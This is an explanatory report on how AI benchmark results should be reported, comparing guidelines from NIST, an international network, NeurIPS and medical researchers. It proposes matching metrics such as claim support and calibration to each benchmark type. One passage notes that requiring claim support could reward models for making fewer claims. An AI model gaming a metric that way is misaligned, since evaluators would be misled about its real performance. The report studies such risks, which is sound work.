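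The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine countries and the European Union, builds on this draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators who use existing tests. It calls summary figures such as mean accuracy "insufficient on their own", but it recommends keeping full logs and recording the settings rather than adding a particular metric. It also advises evaluators to choose metrics that suit their purpose, such as mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. In hiring, for example, one company may worry most about missing strong candidates and another about interviewing weak ones.

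Evaluators often adjust their prompts before the final test, and the international network warns them not to do this on the questions used for the published score. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and 20–30% for the final score. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. On a 500-question benchmark, the split leaves 100 to 150 questions for the final score, and the margin of error on a score of 80% grows from 3.5 points to between 6.4 and 7.8. A larger benchmark could set aside a smaller share for adjustment.

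*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), comes closest to setting a fixed minimum. It proposes that every evaluator disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. These items can apply to any benchmark because none of them depends on the kind of answer a model gives. The post also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

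The law doesn't settle the choice of metrics either. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and China's rules on generative AI cover content safety and transparency. But *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that neither these rules nor NIST's voluntary risk framework mandates a specific benchmark.

### Researchers' checklists

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires submitting authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about error bars. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with accepted papers. Authors can answer "no" if they give a good reason, such as the extra computing required. That may be a fair reason when error bars require training a model several times, but not for the sampling error of a benchmark score. The NeurIPS track for papers on evaluations and datasets follows the main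 conference's call for papers.

*BetterBench*, by Anka Reuel and colleagues (2024), has 46 criteria covering a benchmark's life from design to retirement. Most of the 24 benchmarks they assessed didn't report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues (2025), also covers reporting, but it is mainly about whether an agent's tasks and graders are sound, so that the accuracy score can be trusted. They found that τ-bench counted some empty responses as successes, and that such faults could misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

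*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of 445 benchmark papers, makes eight recommendations, each with a checklist, and notes that not all of them apply to every benchmark. One recommendation is to define the ability being tested and measure its parts separately. For a benchmark presented as a test of research with sources, those parts arguably include finding the right answer and citing evidence for it. A designer would have to infer this, because the checklist doesn't mention support for claims.

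Medical researchers have gone further in adapting their requirements to the task. TRIPOD-LLM, by Jack Gallifant and colleagues (2025), is a reporting guideline for medical studies that use language models. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study. The rest depend on the study's design and task. Studies that evaluate generated text should report measures of quality such as relevance, accuracy and the types of error. These measures come closer than anything in the general checklists to showing whether a source supports each claim, though an error count doesn't necessarily show this.

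| Guideline | Issued by | Who has to follow it | Main reporting requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 draft | NIST | Nobody | Uncertainty, documented methods, qualified claims |
| Automated evaluation guidance | The international network | Nobody | Full logs, uncertainty, metrics that suit the purpose |
| Paper checklist | NeurIPS | Authors must complete it but can answer "no" | Error bars, or a reason for leaving them out |
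| *BetterBench* | Researchers | Nobody | Documentation, replicability, statistical significance |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Researchers | Nobody | Evidence that tasks and graders are sound, known limits |
| *Measuring what Matters* | Researchers | Nobody | A defined ability, evidence of validity, statistical comparisons |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Medical researchers | Authors, if a journal requires it | A common core, plus items for the study's design and task |

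None of these guidelines requires every benchmark to publish a faithfulness rate or a claim support rate.

### Undisclosed settings

The emphasis on documentation is justified because undisclosed settings can change a score considerably. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, has found that a model's score can depend on the prompt, the sampling settings, the software around the model and the company that serves it. Developers often don't disclose all of these. Differences in prompts and settings help explain the 20-point spread in published scores for Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU-Pro.

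Some of these differences are hard for an evaluator to notice. Two companies can offer a model under the same name but store its numbers at different precision or allow it to read different amounts of text. The international network warns that the model's capabilities can differ materially as a result. Outputs can also vary even after the evaluator turns off deliberate randomness, because how a company groups requests for processing affects the calculation.

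Faithfulness and support rates also depend on settings. Chaganti's research agent, for example, supported more of its claims when it could read more of each source. If a standard required a claim support rate but not the settings, a developer could report a figure from favourable settings without explaining how to reproduce it. Settings, unlike claim support, are relevant to every benchmark, so a standard can require them without exceptions.

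### Competing requests for more metrics

A list of required metrics could grow quickly, as the consultation on NIST's draft shows. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want reports to include separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, the variation between runs on each task, and the effect of rewording the instructions. They also want anyone who reports a result to say whether it applies to a system whose work a person checks or one that acts alone.

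The same group had already asked for requirements that depend on the setting. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) models them on industrial Safety Integrity Levels, which set stricter limits on failure where a failure would do more harm. A chatbot that handles payments would therefore need to be more consistent than an internal research assistant. The response illustrates inconsistency with an airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two.

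Neither submission calls for reporting claim support or reasoning faithfulness. The researchers are also asking NIST to adopt measures they designed and tried on only two benchmarks, both for agents. Their argument for repeated runs applies to most tests, but a metric that compares the order of an agent's actions has no use on a multiple-choice exam.

In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil-rights and civil-society organisations ask for stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare, including separate results for each legally protected group. NFHA, the National Fair Housing Alliance, had tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race when recommending houses. Its manual checks found hallucinations and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

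An overall claim support rate could hide differences between groups of users. If a model's sources support 97% of its claims for three quarters of users and 89% for the rest, the overall rate is 95%. Reporting the rate for each group matters a great deal for housing advice, but a set of algebra problems has no user groups to compare. A standard that made every reasonable request compulsory would produce long reports with many empty columns.

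### Metrics that suit each type of benchmark

Each faithfulness metric requires something that many benchmarks don't have. Source faithfulness requires sources, coverage requires a list of the relevant facts, and reasoning faithfulness requires visible reasoning, which some tests also involve editing.

Several kinds of benchmark could ask what year the Forth Bridge opened. If the question is multiple choice, the model replies with a single letter, so graders have no supporting claims to check. If it asks for a short answer, graders can see whether the model abstains when unsure, as well as whether its answer is correct. They can check whether a source gives the year 1890 only if the question comes with a document or the model has to cite one.

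Many benchmarks collect only short answers, which leave little to check. Of the 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, 18.5% used only multiple-choice questions and another 13.2% used only free responses of a few words. In nearly a third of the benchmarks, therefore, the answers were too short to split into several claims, unless the designers also asked for an explanation.

The table matches metrics to six common types. Every type should also have an error bar and documented settings.

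| Type of benchmark | Metrics to publish with accuracy | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice tests | The score from random guessing; calibration | Calibration needs a confidence figure for each answer |
| Short factual questions | Shares wrong and abstained; calibration | Source faithfulness applies only if the model receives or cites sources |
| Answers from documents | Four-cell table of correctness and source faithfulness; abstentions | Some questions should have no answer in the documents |
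| Long cited reports | Claim support rate; share of reports fully supported; share of claims without a citation; coverage | Without a list of relevant facts, publish the number of claims per report instead of coverage |
| Reasoning tasks | Share of answers with valid steps or a complete proof; a named test of reasoning faithfulness | The faithfulness test needs visible reasoning, and sometimes reasoning that testers can edit |
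| Agents | All-runs success; rule violations and their severity; cost | If the agent writes a cited report, the metrics for reports also apply |

Benchmarks that ask for long reports may need a measure other than accuracy, because such reports often have no single final answer. A benchmark can also belong in more than one row. For example, a medical benchmark might give a model several studies, ask which of two drugs to use, and require an explanation with citations. Its designers should publish the four-cell table for the recommendation and a claim support rate for the explanation.

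In their review of AI research benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues also vary their reporting advice by task. For each benchmark, they describe the evidence, the evaluator, the metric and the conclusions that these can support. In one test of related-work sections, the faithfulness scores for whole sections include cases where the software failed to parse the citations. Two benchmarks could therefore both follow a rule to "publish faithfulness" even though one benchmark's score partly measures formatting.

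The terms in such a rule also need definitions. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025) notes that researchers have no settled definition of hallucination. If a standard required a "hallucination rate", some benchmark designers would count false statements and others would count unsupported ones.

### A fixed minimum

A fixed minimum set of measurements makes results easier to compare and stops developers from leaving out those on which their model does badly. This approach works well within a single testing programme. CDO Magazine describes one in which developers submit their models and NIST supplies the datasets, scoring methods and metrics. All the models are run on the same tests, so they all get the same measurements.

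ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST method that organisations can use to build AI assessments for their own purposes instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital and a bank could each get more useful results, but these wouldn't be directly comparable.

How much work a fixed minimum takes depends on what it includes. Once graders have separated wrong answers from abstentions, publishing both shares takes almost no extra work. But for a benchmark that tests 20 models on 1,000 questions, running every question five times increases the number of responses from 20,000 to 100,000. Checking a judge model against 200 human-labelled claims for each tested model takes 4,000 labels, or about 133 hours at two minutes each. A large company could easily do that, but a small university team might not publish the benchmark at all if it had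 to. The international network says it is still an open question which practices evaluators with limited resources should prioritize.

A compulsory metric can also produce a number that doesn't measure what its name suggests. AI Idea Bench, one of the tests in the review by Zhang and colleagues, estimates whether a research idea is feasible partly from how often other papers cite related work. Those citations don't show that the idea's proposed steps would work. Designers who had to fill in a "faithfulness" column for a test without sources might use a similar substitute.

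Requiring benchmarks to report claim support could also reward models for making fewer claims. If the rule required coverage only where a list of relevant facts exists, the other benchmarks would not measure what a model had left out. ISED warns more generally that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming.

### Justified omissions

Alternatively, designers could report what applies and give a reason for anything they leave out. This takes less work and avoids meaningless figures, but it works only if someone rejects bad reasons. The NeurIPS checklist has asked about error bars since 2021, yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, which came from NeurIPS and five other conferences between 2018 and 2024, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure doesn't isolate the checklist's effect, because it covers earlier years and other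 conferences. It does suggest that asking a question authors can answer with "no" is not enough to change common practice.

Designers could also abuse the exemption by writing "not applicable" when they mean "too expensive". A standard can make this harder by separating the two answers:

Claim support is not applicable when each answer is one letter and the model receives no documents. It is applicable but not measured when the answers cite sources that the evaluators had no budget to check.

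Readers should treat the first as a normal feature of the benchmark and the second as a gap in the evidence.

The better rule combines the two approaches, as TRIPOD-LLM does. For every benchmark, designers would publish the settings, the number of questions, an error bar and, where those categories apply, the shares of correct, wrong and abstained answers. Other metrics would be compulsory only when the benchmark has the features needed to measure them. If it supplies documents or asks for citations, designers would have to report how well the sources support the answers, at least for a random sample. If it tests agents that act without supervision, they would have to report repeated runs. Designers who can't afford a required metric could still publish the benchmark if they marked that metric as not measured.

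A designer could still evade this rule, for example by no longer asking for citations so as not to have to check them. But readers could see that change in the benchmark's instructions, and a test without citations would appeal less to anyone comparing research tools.

The rule could be strict without having legal force. In a separate draft on AI documentation, NIST explains that words such as "shall" in a voluntary standard only define what counts as conforming to it. Nobody would have to follow the standard, but a company that claimed to follow it would have to publish every figure that applied. Conferences, leaderboards and buyers could decide whether to accept benchmarks that don't conform.

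Even a strict standard would need an exception for the test questions. Once they are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not. ISED believes that only withholding a large part of a test substantially reduces this risk. Transcripts also reveal the questions, so requiring designers to publish every transcript could ruin the benchmark. Designers can instead release the totals and a sample of transcripts, and let a trusted outside body check the rest.
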